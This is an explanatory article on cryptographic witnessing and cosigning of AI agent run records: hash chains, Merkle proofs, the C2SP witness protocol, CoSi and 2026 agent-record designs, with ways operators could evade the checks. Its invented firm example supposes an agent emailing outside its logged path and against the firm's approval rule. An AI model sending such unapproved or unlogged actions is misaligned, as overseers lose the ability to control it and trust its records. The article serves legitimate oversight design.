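# Third-party witnessing and cosigning of AI agent run records

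## What is an agent's run record, and what does it mean to witness one?

Third-party witnessing of AI agent records is a set of methods for making the account of what an AI agent did credible to people who do not trust the company that ran it. An agent here is a large language model working inside a program, called the harness, that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The harness drives this loop by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back, and it normally also writes down what happened. This stored account, the run record, contains the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and results of one run, with their order and times.

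The operator runs the agent and keeps its run record, and may be harmed by what the record shows. The verifier, such as an auditor, a customer or a court, checks the record later and usually was not present when the agent acted. An outside witness can help the verifier in two different ways: by making it impossible to change the operator's record without detection, or by keeping a separate account of what the agent did.

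### One run and its record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented teaching example. A firm has a document agent that may read one matter folder, summarise it and email documents. On 4 March 2026 the agent sends an email, logged as tx-19. The log entry includes the agent's version, the user account it acted for, the name of the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the number of the permission it relied on (grant g-5531) and the time, 10:02:14.

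A whole run leaves more entries than that. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format in an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Their entry types are user, assistant, tool-call, tool-result, reasoning and system-event. In those types, a run of Zhao's agent with three tool calls might look like this:

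| No. | Type | What the entry holds | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | Request to summarise the folder and email the summary | The user |
| 2 | tool-call | Read the folder | The model |
| 3 | tool-result | Text of the documents | The file store |
| 4 | tool-call | Save the summary as a file | The model |
| 5 | tool-result | Name of the saved file | The file store |
| 6 | tool-call | Send the email: recipient, attachment fingerprint, grant g-5531 | The model, with the time added by the harness |
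| 7 | tool-result | Notice that the mail gateway accepted the email | The mail gateway |
| 8 | assistant | Report that the work is done | The model |

The harness writes all eight lines, although their content comes from several sources. Even entry 7 is the harness's copy of the gateway's reply. This is the usual arrangement. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found no writer other than the harness in any of them.

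A harness that is faulty or set up to falsify records can therefore write an incorrect line. Anyone with write access to the file, including the operator, can also change the line later. Most such records are plain text, which, as Birkholz and colleagues note, an ordinary text editor can modify. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026), another Internet-Draft, likewise describes operator-controlled audit logs as "mutable by the operator".

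Zhao's firm has two more logs relevant to the email. Its authorization server, the system that issues permissions, recorded at 10:02:11 that the user had approved grant g-5531 for that recipient and that attachment. Its mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with an attachment fingerprint it computed itself. Both logs agree with the agent's log, and the three together are much better evidence than the agent's log alone. But the firm's own identity team and IT department export the two additional logs, so those logs are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. A customer in a dispute with the firm might reasonably want more independent evidence.

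### How a later change becomes visible

The fingerprint in entry 6 is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, state the two properties that matter: the function h is easy to compute, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). If someone changes the recipient in entry 6, the hash of that entry changes too. A verifier can detect the change only by comparing the new hash with a copy of the old one kept where the editor could not reach it, because an operator who stores the record and its hash together can replace both.

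To sign data digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a tag that anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a valid tag for an altered entry. But an operator who holds the key can alter the entry and sign it again. For this reason, Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, call for signed records of the computations behind published results and require that the results' author not hold the signing key. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade the protection of agent records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Their definition of the signed level leaves open whose key is used, which can matter more to an outside verifier than the level itself.

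Signing entries one by one also leaves a gap. If the operator deletes entry 6 entirely, the signatures on the other seven remain valid. A hash chain closes this gap by computing a running value over the entries e₁, e₂ and so on:

yⱼ = H(yⱼ₋₁, eⱼ)

Each value depends on everything before it, so altering or removing entry 6 breaks the link to entry 7, and the final value y₈ fixes all eight entries and their order. An operator who controls the whole file can still cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain, or change an early entry and recompute every later value. A verifier who got y₈ from someone else can detect either change. As Zhao says of the example firm's log, a successful check without an externally held value cannot rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain.

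Checking a chain is slow, because the verifier has to work through all the entries between the one in question and the value held outside. A Merkle tree does the same job with far less data. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs those, until one value remains, the root. For the eight entries above, a proof that entry 6 belongs to the record needs three hashes:

1. The hash of entry 5 combines with the hash of entry 6.
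2. The joint hash of entries 7 and 8 combines with that result.
3. The joint hash of entries 1 to 4 combines with that, and gives the root.

If the result equals the root that the verifier already holds, entry 6 is unchanged. The number of hashes in the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the log adds one hash. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) reports that for a log of 80 million events, a proof from their tree takes about 3 KB, while a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. The operator also doesn't have to hand over the other entries, since the verifier gets only their hashes.

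The last step is to get a trusted timestamp, which puts the root and its date outside the operator's control. The operator sends the root to an outside service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never receives the emails or documents. If the operator changes the recipient in entry 6 a week later, the altered record's root will no longer match the stamped one, and a new stamp would carry the later date.

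A timestamp protects a record only from the moment of stamping. Haber and Stornetta point out that any amount of time may pass between a document's creation and its timestamp, so in general a timestamp is evidence only against back-dating. If an agent's record is stamped at midnight, it could have been edited at any time that day before then. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) add that a document can be shown to have been created after a given moment only if it reports something nobody could have predicted before then.

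### Where these methods come from

The 1991 paper starts from the laboratory notebook. Inventors wrote dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages so that tampering would leave marks, and a notary or manager periodically signed the book as an impartial witness. Digital files offer neither safeguard by default. Haber and Stornetta first consider a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. It exposes private documents, needs a lot of storage, and fails if the service loses or corrupts its copy. Hashes and signatures address those three problems, but it is harder to prevent a fourth, that the service might collude with a client and issue a false date.

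One of their two remedies links the certificates. Certificate n contains the client's hash and the time, the hash and time from certificate n − 1, and a hash of that earlier certificate's linking data. To back-date a document, the service would have to fit it into a sequence whose next certificates other clients already hold. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain too long for even the most suspicious challenger to check. Publishing the latest hash makes that harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with Surety's then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

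The other remedy spreads trust over many people. The document's hash feeds a pseudorandom generator, which picks k other users, and each of them signs the hash with the time. To cheat, someone needs a document whose hash picks only accomplices. If a fraction ε of users is dishonest, finding one takes about ε⁻ᵏ attempts. If 90% of users are dishonest and k = 500, that is close to 10²³ attempts. Modern cosigning normally uses a fixed list of witnesses instead of a random draw, but it similarly assumes that not all of the signers will cheat together.

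Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed a different threat, an intruder who seizes the machine that writes the log. Their conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the method in full. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It authenticates each entry under the current key, replaces that key with its hash, and erases the old one. Hashing runs only one way, so an intruder who arrives later cannot recover the earlier keys or forge the earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge there that once the attacker is in control, the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". The scheme therefore gives no protection against an operator who means to deceive from the start of a run, because that operator controls the machine before the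 first entry is written.

Crosby and Wallach treat the party that keeps the log as untrusted. Auditors collect the log's signed commitments and demand proof that each later version contains the earlier ones unchanged. The design assumes that at least one auditor cannot be corrupted. It also depends on auditors checking the entries, because the log's keeper can tamper undetected with any entry it knows nobody will check.

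### Two kinds of witness

Today's log witness does much the same work as those auditors. It is an outside party that checks that a log has only grown, then signs the log's checkpoint, which is the log's signed statement of its size and root hash at one moment. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines this signature to mean that, as of the stated time, the largest consistent version of the log the witness has observed has this root. The witness need not have read any entries. For the email run, its signature means that the eight lines, if they are in the log under that root, have been fixed since that time, but not that they are true.

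An event witness vouches for something it observed. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives this role to the services that an agent calls. Each service signs a statement of what it received and returned, using a key that neither the agent nor the operator holds. In the email run, an outside mail provider could sign for the delivery of tx-19. The provider would know nothing about the folder or the summary and could not tell whether the operator later edited entry 2.

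Zhao's case also shows the difference between witnessing a log and witnessing the events it records. The firm hands over an agent log with an intact hash chain and valid signatures. The log records three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. A log witness who had cosigned this log every minute would have found nothing wrong, because nobody rewrote anything. On one reading, the fourth email never entered the log, and only a party that saw it go out can reveal it. Even then, the gateway's record does not settle who sent it. The agent may have acted outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

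Papers in this field use the word "witness" in ways that blur this difference. Figuera calls each service that signs for a call a witness, but also describes a "witness-cosigned" log, whose witnesses are outsiders who check it. An Internet-Draft on agent records, posted to the IETF in 2026, defines a witness as an independent party that verifies checkpoints and countersigns them. In the *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026), also an Internet-Draft, the "witness root" is a value that anyone can recompute from the same inputs, and producing it requires no outside party.

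The term "attestation" is used even more loosely. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) quotes two official definitions, one about signed measurements stored in hardware and one about a statement that something meets specified requirements. It advises writers to qualify the word. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses remote attestation as evidence about the environment that produced an audit record. Keita and Homan use "attestation" to mean an observer's signed record of a computation.

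"Notarization" can mean entering a signed statement in a log, as in the supply-chain architecture, or signing to acknowledge a call one has received, as in Figuera's title. In the supply-chain architecture, a "receipt" is a signed proof that a statement is in the log. In Figuera's protocol, the called service signs the receipt. In other products that Figuera surveys, the signer is the agent platform or a go-between that the operator runs, so the receipt adds no outside party. It is therefore useful to know who signed a receipt and what that signer could see.

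Neither kind of witness judges whether the agent behaved well. On 6 March, Zhao's agent emails an attachment to press@example.net after the user confirms in its chat window. Suppose a log witness had cosigned that entry within seconds and an outside mail provider had signed for the delivery. Both signatures would be valid, but the email would still break the firm's rule that a person must first approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment. To establish the breach, an auditor needs the text of the rule and a complete log of grants that contains none for this email. Even then, the auditor would not know what the user meant by the confirmation.

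## How does a witness cosign a log, step by step?

Suppose the firm in Zhao's example puts its agent's run record in a transparency log, an append-only list organised as a Merkle tree. Each time the list grows, the firm signs a new checkpoint. The firm can still keep two versions of the log. It can show an unhappy customer a version in which email tx-19 went to the recipient the user had approved, and show its auditor one in which the same email went to a different address. Both versions are append-only, carry valid signatures, and yield valid proofs for their own entries, so the customer and the auditor can each check everything they receive and find nothing wrong.

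This is a split view, and the log's own signature cannot prevent it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, acknowledges that a log can defeat the specified auditing methods this way and concludes that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The log was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

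If the customer and the auditor compared checkpoints, they would find two different roots for the same size, both signed by the firm. Log designers call such comparisons gossip. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) objects that gossip detects fraud only after it has happened, and that an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block it. In the firm's case, a simpler obstacle is that the customer and the auditor may never hear of each other.

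*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) describes proofs that let a client check a later version of a log against an earlier one it has stored. Most verifiers see a log only once and store nothing, so a log witness stores the earlier version for them. Verifiers then accept only checkpoints that carry witnesses' signatures.

### The checkpoint

The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP) publishes formats that let logs and witnesses from different makers work together. According to its project page, these documents are specifications, not standards. Each document's maintainers decide on changes without seeking a wider consensus, and version numbers track the changes.

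In the April 2026 text of *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a checkpoint has three required lines, then a blank line and the log's signature. For the firm's log at five entries, it would look like this:

```
firm.example/agent-log
5
(root hash R5)

— firm.example/agent-log (the log's signature)
```

The first line, the origin, identifies the log. The second gives the number of entries, and the third gives the root hash. A log may add more lines, but the specification discourages this because people who monitor the log cannot audit them.

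The specification also forbids a log from signing any checkpoint inconsistent with one it signed earlier. Two checkpoints are inconsistent if no consistency proof can connect them. The rule alone does not stop a dishonest operator, but anyone who holds two inconsistent checkpoints with valid signatures can show that the log misbehaved or that someone else had its key. Syta and colleagues treat key theft as a serious threat because a thief could show false logs to chosen victims without the real operator knowing.

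### The exchange between the log and the witness

The April 2026 version of the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* needs only one web request per cosignature. The witness starts with a list of the logs it serves and their public keys. For each log, it has to store only the latest checkpoint it cosigned.

The log's server sends the witness three things: the size of the last checkpoint it believes this witness cosigned, a consistency proof from that size to the new one, and the new checkpoint with the log's signature. The proof may contain at most 63 hashes, which is enough for a log of 2⁶² entries. The witness then works through these steps:

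1. It looks up the origin in its list. If it does not know the log, it refuses (error 404).
2. It checks the log's signature against the public key in its list. If no signature passes, it refuses (error 403).
3. It checks that the old size is no larger than the new size. If it is larger, the request makes no sense (error 400).
4. It compares the old size in the request with the size in its own storage, or with zero if it has never cosigned this log. If they differ, it refuses and sends back the size it has stored (error 409).
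5. It checks the consistency proof against its stored root and the new root. If the proof fails, it refuses (error 422). If the two sizes are equal, the log has not grown, so the two roots must be identical (otherwise error 409).
6. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
7. It returns its cosignature, with its own timestamp.

A size mismatch at step 4 is usually harmless. The witness may have saved a checkpoint and sent a reply that never arrived, so the log's server still has the old size. The server reads the current size in the error message, builds a new proof from that size and tries again. A server with no record of the witness's latest size can send an old size of zero to get the right one.

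The failures at step 5 are more serious. Two different roots for the same size, both signed by the log, prove that the log has forked. A failed proof between two different sizes is weaker evidence, because a faulty server could have sent a bad proof for an honest log. Under the specification, the witness may keep such a request as possible evidence of misbehaviour, but must not cosign.

The witness must save before it replies, and it must treat the comparison in step 4 and the saving in step 6 as one indivisible operation. Suppose it has stored size 5 and receives two requests at the same time, one for size 6 and one for size 8. If it checks both against size 5, saves 8 and then saves 6, its saved record no longer covers two entries that it already cosigned. The operator could then replace those two entries and get a cosignature on the new version too.

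A witness that has never seen a log has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one. The old size is zero, the proof is empty, and the witness signs any properly signed checkpoint it receives. It can detect only changes made after that first checkpoint.

### A log grows from five entries to eight

The eight lines of the firm's email run become entries 0 to 7 in the log, because entries are numbered from zero. Suppose the witness cosigned the log at size 5, after entry 4, in which the file store returned the name of the saved summary. The agent then sends the email (entry 5), the mail gateway accepts it (entry 6) and the agent reports that it has finished (entry 7). The log's server then requests a cosignature at size 8.

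Laurie and colleagues add two rules to the basic Merkle tree. The log puts a 0x00 byte before each entry it hashes and a 0x01 byte before each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the number that go in the left branch is the largest power of two below the total. With five entries, four go to the left and one to the right.

Write h4 for the hash of entry 4, and so on, and H(x, y) for the joint hash of x and y. Let A be the hash for the whole group of entries 0 to 3, and P the joint hash of entries 6 and 7. The two trees then look like this:

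```
   size 5                 size 8

     R5                     R8
    /  \                  /    \
   A    h4              A        B
                               /   \
                             C       P
                            / \     / \
                          h4   h5 h6   h7
```

The consistency proof is the list h4, h5, P, A. The witness already holds the old root, R5, and the request contains the new root, R8. It rebuilds both:

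1. C = H(h4, h5)
2. B = H(C, P)
3. H(A, h4) must equal the stored root R5.
4. H(A, B) must equal the new root R8.

If both comparisons succeed, entries 0 to 4 are the same in the two trees, because both roots are computed from A and h4, which together determine all five entries. The witness doesn't need h6 or h7, since P covers both. Using four hashes saves little in such a small log, but the method scales well. By the bound Laurie and colleagues give, a log of 20 million entries never needs more than 26 hashes.

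Suppose the operator edits entry 3, the tool call that saved the summary, to change what the agent wrote. The hash of entry 3 changes, so the group hash A changes to A′, and the new checkpoint contains the root H(A′, B). The operator has to put one hash for the group into the proof. If the operator uses A′, line 4 succeeds but line 3 gives H(A′, h4), which is not the R5 that the witness stored. If the operator uses the original A, line 3 succeeds but line 4 gives R8, which is not the root in the new checkpoint. Either way, the witness refuses to sign, although it cannot tell which of the first five entries changed. The proof could pass only if the operator found two different inputs with the same hash.

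The operator might try to get around this by proving growth from size 3. Entries 0 to 2 are unchanged, so a valid proof exists from that size to the altered log. In step 4 of the exchange, the witness therefore accepts only a proof that starts from its own stored size, which is five because it has cosigned five entries.

The check does not restrict what entries 5 to 7 contain, because the witness has not seen them before. As with a timestamp, the operator could have edited them before requesting the cosignature, but has much less time to do so when requesting one every few seconds rather than once a day.

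The witness sees only hashes, but hashes can leak short or predictable entries, because someone can hash likely guesses and look for a match. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* addresses this problem in a log of email addresses by replacing each address with the output of a function that only the server can compute but anyone can check.

### What exactly the witness signs

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the full title of the tlog-cosignature specification, defines two kinds of cosignature. The older kind uses Ed25519, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. The witness puts two lines in front of the checkpoint's text and signs the result:

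```
cosignature/v1
time 1772618540
firm.example/agent-log
8
(root hash R8)
```

The fixed first line keeps anyone from presenting the signature as a different kind of statement. The time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 10:02:20 UTC on 4 March 2026. Because the time is part of the signed text, changing it later would invalidate the cosignature. The signed text does not include the log's own signature.

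The witness returns one line with its name, a short key identifier, the timestamp and the signature. The log's server adds this line to the checkpoint below its own signature. A checkpoint can carry lines from several witnesses, because software that reads it must ignore signatures from unknown keys. If the text being signed has extra lines, the witness signs those too but makes no claim about them. For example, if an operator wrote "all tool calls logged" there, the cosignature would not be evidence that the statement is true.

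The newer kind, which the specification recommends for new systems, uses ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It also covers the witness's name but not any extra lines. Each signature takes 2,420 bytes instead of 64, and each public key takes 1,312 bytes instead of 32. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains that Google's TrustFabric team supports the change because an attacker who could forge witness signatures with a quantum computer could add whatever cosignatures a false checkpoint needed, and split views might go undetected. Hashes are in much less danger, so the trees can stay as they are. The team's test witnesses already return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures.

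If Ed25519 became forgeable in the 2030s, a forger could produce a cosignature dated 2026, so a court checking an old run record could no longer rely on the cosignature's date alone.

### Checking a cosigned entry offline

Months after the run, the customer wants to check entry 5, the email. The firm gives the customer the text of the entry and a small proof file. According to *proof* (2026), a package for the Go programming language, such a file contains the entry's position in the log, the hashes of an inclusion proof, the checkpoint with its signatures, and optional extra data.

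The customer also needs a policy, which lists the log's public key, the public keys of the witnesses, and the quorum, meaning how many of them must have signed. Valsorda's keyserver, for example, requires two out of three. The customer should not take the policy from the firm on trust, because a dishonest firm could fill it with witnesses it controls. With the policy in hand, the customer's software does the following:

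1. It rebuilds the root from the text of the entry and the three hashes in the inclusion proof (h4, P and A), and compares it with the root in the checkpoint.
2. It checks the log's signature on the checkpoint.
3. It counts the valid cosignatures from witnesses on the list and accepts the entry if they reach the quorum.

The software doesn't contact the log or the witnesses, so the check works even if the firm has shut down its log. Valsorda compares the proof file to a large signature and the policy to a public key, because the same two inputs always give the same answer.

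He also notes that an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one on its subject. The customer could hold a valid proof for the email and not know that a later entry corrects it. Finding the correction requires a monitor, the usual name for someone who reads the whole log.

A log can also mislead a monitor without rewriting anything. Sigsum (2021), a design note from a project that runs logs of signed checksums, describes an attack in which the witnesses cosign a series of growing checkpoints while the log keeps giving the monitor an old one. An attacker then adds a malicious entry and gets the next checkpoint cosigned. The victim accepts the entry because the proof is valid. The monitor sees the entry much later or never, and nobody can prove misbehaviour afterwards because neither the log nor the witnesses broke any rule.

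The timestamps on cosignatures address this attack, since a monitor can reject a checkpoint whose cosignatures are too old. Valsorda left this check out of his first version and later added it in about 15 lines of code. The check requires a log to keep collecting fresh cosignatures even when it has no new entries, which his log does once a day. The witness protocol still leaves open how monitors should get their checkpoints, and notes that monitors may need more cosignatures than ordinary verifiers do.

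### What a single cosignature means

The customer in this example sees one checkpoint, with perhaps two cosignatures, and none of the earlier checkpoints. In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a November 2022 message to Sigsum's mailing list, Niels Möller asked what a cosignature means in isolation. If a verifier has a whole series from one witness, each cosignature shows that the earlier entries are still in the log. But a single cosignature might be the first the witness ever made. Möller suggested that it is a claim about the witness rather than the log, namely that the witness has seen this state and can therefore detect later changes.

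Rasmus Dahlberg disagreed in part. He said a cosignature means "From my local vantage point, the log's state is append-only", and accepted that this is trivial for a witness's first cosignature. He added that a cosignature does not rule out a split view. It means only that nobody has shown one to this witness, so a user needs cosignatures from several independent witnesses to be convinced.

After Sigsum added timestamps to its cosignatures, Möller proposed a more exact reading of a cosignature. The witness claims that it has observed this tree, published by this log, that this was the log's most recent publication it had seen at the stated time, and that the tree includes every entry from this log that it has ever cosigned. On this reading, the consistency proof is only an efficient way to support the last claim. A witness that kept and published complete copies of the log could make the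 same claim without a Merkle tree.

Möller's reading helps explain how one cosignature can help two strangers. Suppose the customer holds a proof for the email entry, with a cosignature from a witness W. A week later, the auditor reads the whole log under a newer checkpoint that W has also cosigned. If W is honest, the auditor's copy must contain the customer's entry, so the customer benefits from the auditor's work.

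The argument fails if the two rely on different witnesses. Möller points out that a log could then show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. Syta and colleagues give the same warning in a footnote. A sound policy therefore requires enough cosignatures that any two accepted checkpoints share at least one honest witness. Möller also suggested making the log commit to a tree before the witness identifies itself, so that the tree could not be tailored to that witness. C2SP's protocol cannot use this defence, because the log's server starts each exchange by contacting a specific witness.

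Möller elsewhere describes a cosignature more loosely, as evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to "un-publish". The benefit to the verifier then depends on monitors later reading the entry and witnesses refusing to sign a log that omits it. If nobody reads a run record, a cosignature still fixes its text but does little to deter a dishonest operator.

### CoSi and the move to separate signatures

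Syta and colleagues proposed witness cosigning for any authority whose signing key is worth stealing, such as a certificate issuer, a time service or a supplier of software updates. The authority sends each statement to its witnesses before any client sees it. Someone who steals the authority's key must then either steal enough of the witnesses' keys too or show the forged statement to honest witnesses and risk exposure.

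They wanted groups of thousands of witnesses. The root directory of internet names, for instance, might have as witnesses the operators of all the top-level domains, of which there were over 1,000. Collecting and checking thousands of signatures one by one would be slow, so their protocol, CoSi, merges them into one. It uses a mathematical group with a public generator G. Witness number i has a secret key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. The authority sits at the top of a tree of witnesses, and each round has four phases:

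1. **Announcement.** The authority sends word down the tree that a round has begun.
2. **Commitment.** Each witness picks a random secret vᵢ and computes Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. It multiplies this by the values from the witnesses below it and passes the product up. The authority ends up with V, the product of them all.
3. **Challenge.** The authority hashes V together with the statement S to get c = H(V, S), and sends c and S down the tree.
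4. **Response.** Each witness computes rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, adds the responses from below and passes the sum up. The authority ends up with r, the sum of them all.

The signature is the pair (c, r). A verifier multiplies the witnesses' public keys into one key, X, and computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel out, which leaves V, and the verifier checks that H(V, S) equals c. One check is enough for any number of witnesses. If some witnesses are missing, the signature lists them and the verifier leaves their keys out of X.

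In tests with a simulated delay of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses, 8,192 witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average. The largest test ran 33,825 witnesses on 32 physical machines, so these figures come from a testbed rather than thousands of independent organisations. When nearly all witnesses took part, the combined signature was less than 100 bytes. Collecting a separate signature from each witness was simpler, and faster for small groups, but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

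Current logs use small groups of witnesses. Valsorda chose three for his keyserver, and three Ed25519 signatures with their timestamps take up 216 bytes, so merging them into one would save almost no space. Witnesses that sign separately also don't need to coordinate. The log's server sends requests to all the witnesses in parallel and stops when it has enough replies, which adds less than a second in Valsorda's system. In the basic version of CoSi, by contrast, the authority has to restart the round if a witness drops out partway through.

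The formats have also become less suited to CoSi. CoSi requires all witnesses to sign the same statement, but each C2SP witness signs a text that includes its own timestamp. Syta and colleagues' implementation of CoSi also relies on elliptic curves, which the move to ML-DSA is meant to replace.

CoSi's witnesses were meant to do more than today's log witnesses. Syta and colleagues wanted them to run any quick check they could, such as whether a timestamp is plausible, and even to rebuild software from its source code if time allowed. Since such checks can take too long, they suggested collecting two signatures, one to show that the witnesses had seen a statement and another to show that they had validated it. C2SP's cosignature specification allows something similar. A witness operator may attach further claims to a key, such as that it also keeps a full copy of the log, but has to tell verifiers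 about them separately because the cosignature does not state them.

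## How have cosigned logs been adapted to AI agents?

C2SP's witness protocol works the same way whatever a log contains, so Zhao's firm could already put its agent's run records in a log and ask witnesses to cosign it. The 2026 designs for agents mostly deal with other matters, such as what counts as an entry and who signs it. Of the seven in the table below, only the Agent Record has log witnesses who check that a log has only been added to.

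Five of the seven designs are Internet-Drafts. *The Agent Record* (2026), whose author is listed only as "1F916 Maintainer", describes a log of each agent's history. Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026) covers consequential actions such as payments, and the conversation format by Birkholz and colleagues covers whole sessions. The *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* packages a finished run. Clifford's *The Testimony Record* (2026) proposes a format for recording what a system believed as well as what it did. The other two designs are open-source tools, Kuan's *halo-record* (2026) and DevGurav's *hark* (2026).

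| Design | One entry | Time of sealing | Signer | Outside party | What a verifier can check without the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's *Agent Record* | An event in an agent's history, such as a key change or a hash of its memory | Every 5 minutes in the existing registry | The registry, and sometimes the agent | Log witnesses, who countersign each root | That the log has only grown since a witness first saw it |
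| Emirdag | One consequential action | After each action | The operator | A custodian, who keeps the log and signs receipts | Signatures and the record's place in the chain |
| Birkholz and colleagues (conversations) | A message, tool call, tool result or similar step | Left open; one signature covers the session | Left open | Optional SCITT service | The signature |
| *COGITATOR* | One tool call, including blocked ones | After the run | Nobody | Optional SCITT service | That the files match a given root |
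| Clifford | A belief, a piece of evidence, a conflict, a decision or an approval | Whenever the system adds an integrity entry | Depends on the scheme | Optional timestamp authority | That a digest covers the listed entries, and any timestamp |
| *halo-record* | One tool call, model call, data access or approval | As the tool writes each record | Nobody | Optional witness, who stores a count and a hash | That the chain is intact and fits the stored hash |
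| *hark* | One model call, tool result, clock reading or attempted connection, among others | Chained during the run, with a signed root | The operator | Optional public log | The signature, and the root's presence in the public log |

### The Agent Record

A company called a registry keeps an append-only log for each agent. Most of the entries that Maintainer specifies record something other than tool calls, such as changes of signing key, claims that other agents make about this one, and seals, which are hashes of content stored elsewhere, usually the agent's memory. Zhao's firm could seal its eight-line run record the same way, keeping the text itself and giving the registry only the hash.

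The registry chains the events and also builds a Merkle tree over them, with the hashing rules used for website certificates. At regular intervals it signs the new root. A witness then does five things:

1. It fetches the latest checkpoint.
2. It checks the registry's signature, using a key that did not arrive in the same response.
3. It checks a consistency proof against the last root that it saw itself.
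4. It signs a line of text.
5. It publishes the signature in a place where the registry cannot write.

For a log of eight events, the signed line would look like this:

```
1f916.witness.v1:registry.example:firm-agent:8:(root hash)
```

The last step differs from C2SP's protocol, in which the witness returns its cosignature to the log's server. A dishonest server can stop providing an old cosignature that has become inconvenient. In the Agent Record, the registry can't delete what a witness has published, including any notice that the witness refused to sign.

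The first step also differs in that the witness fetches the checkpoint instead of waiting for a request. Registries must serve checkpoints to anyone, without requiring a login, so a witness could collect one before identifying itself. This makes Möller's defence against trees tailored to a particular witness possible, although Maintainer does not propose it.

However, the signed line contains no time. Maintainer requires the published record to include the checkpoint's creation time, but the registry sets that time. The draft still treats witnessed checkpoints as dating an event to within one interval. That works only if the place of publication reliably shows when the signature appeared, or if the witness compares the registry's time with its own clock, a check that is not among the five steps.

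Maintainer's main security claim is that "a registry rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes" and the Merkle arithmetic also verifies. The draft calls the second condition impossible, so the claim, read literally, means that a rewrite is always detectable, even if every witness colludes.

The arithmetic can expose a changed entry, as the failed proofs for entry 3 showed, but only if somebody holds the old root and runs the check. If the registry and all the witnesses discard the old root and sign a new one, a customer who arrives a month later will find a log whose proofs all pass. The customer could detect the rewrite only with an old root that survived elsewhere, perhaps in a saved export of the agent's record.

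Under Maintainer's rules, a log counts as "witnessed" if one witness has countersigned it and the verifier got that witness's key independently. There is no quorum requirement, so one dishonest witness can be enough to make a customer who relies on it accept a rewritten log. If four other witnesses follow the same log, they hold proof of the rewrite, but the customer learns of it only by looking up what they published.

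Even if every witness is honest, a registry can create a split view by showing different witnesses different logs from the start, as Möller warns. Maintainer acknowledges split views and notes that any two parties who compare roots can detect them. The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Once an honest witness has signed a root, the registry cannot rewrite the entries under it without leaving two incompatible roots, and anyone who obtains both can prove the rewrite.

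Maintainer tells verifiers to report one of four results:

- **Witnessed:** all proofs pass, and a witness whose key the verifier already had confirms that the log grew from an earlier root.
- **Consistent but unwitnessed:** all proofs pass under a registry key that the verifier already had, but no such witness has signed.
- **Unanchored:** all proofs pass, but every key came from the material being checked.
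- **Diverged:** a proof fails, a key is wrong, a witness refused the root, or two roots conflict.

The "unanchored" result exists because a forger can invent a record, sign it with a new key and supply that key with the record, so that every signature passes. The project's own verifier accepted such forgeries. Two outside reviewers examined it within a day and each found a different case of this flaw. The project later found the same flaw in the default way of running the program.

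The requirement for growth from an earlier root also came from review. A registry can rename the log to make any witness start over with no earlier root for comparison. The signed line has the same format whether or not the witness checked the log against an earlier root, so the statement that the log grew correctly must go outside the signed text, where the signature does not protect it.

The project also found that its verifier accepted forged proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries. The code halved the log's size with an operation that some programming languages limit to 32 bits, so the calculation stopped before it reached the old root.

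### SCITT and the two drafts that use it

SCITT stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It is the supply-chain architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It was written with software in mind, for statements such as a list of a program's components or the result of a security scan. If Zhao's firm used it for the email tx-19, the steps would be these:

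1. The firm, as issuer, signs a statement that contains the log entry or only its hash.
2. It sends this signed statement to a transparency service, which keeps an append-only log.
3. The service checks the firm's signature and its own admission rules, then adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a receipt, its signed proof that the log contains the statement.
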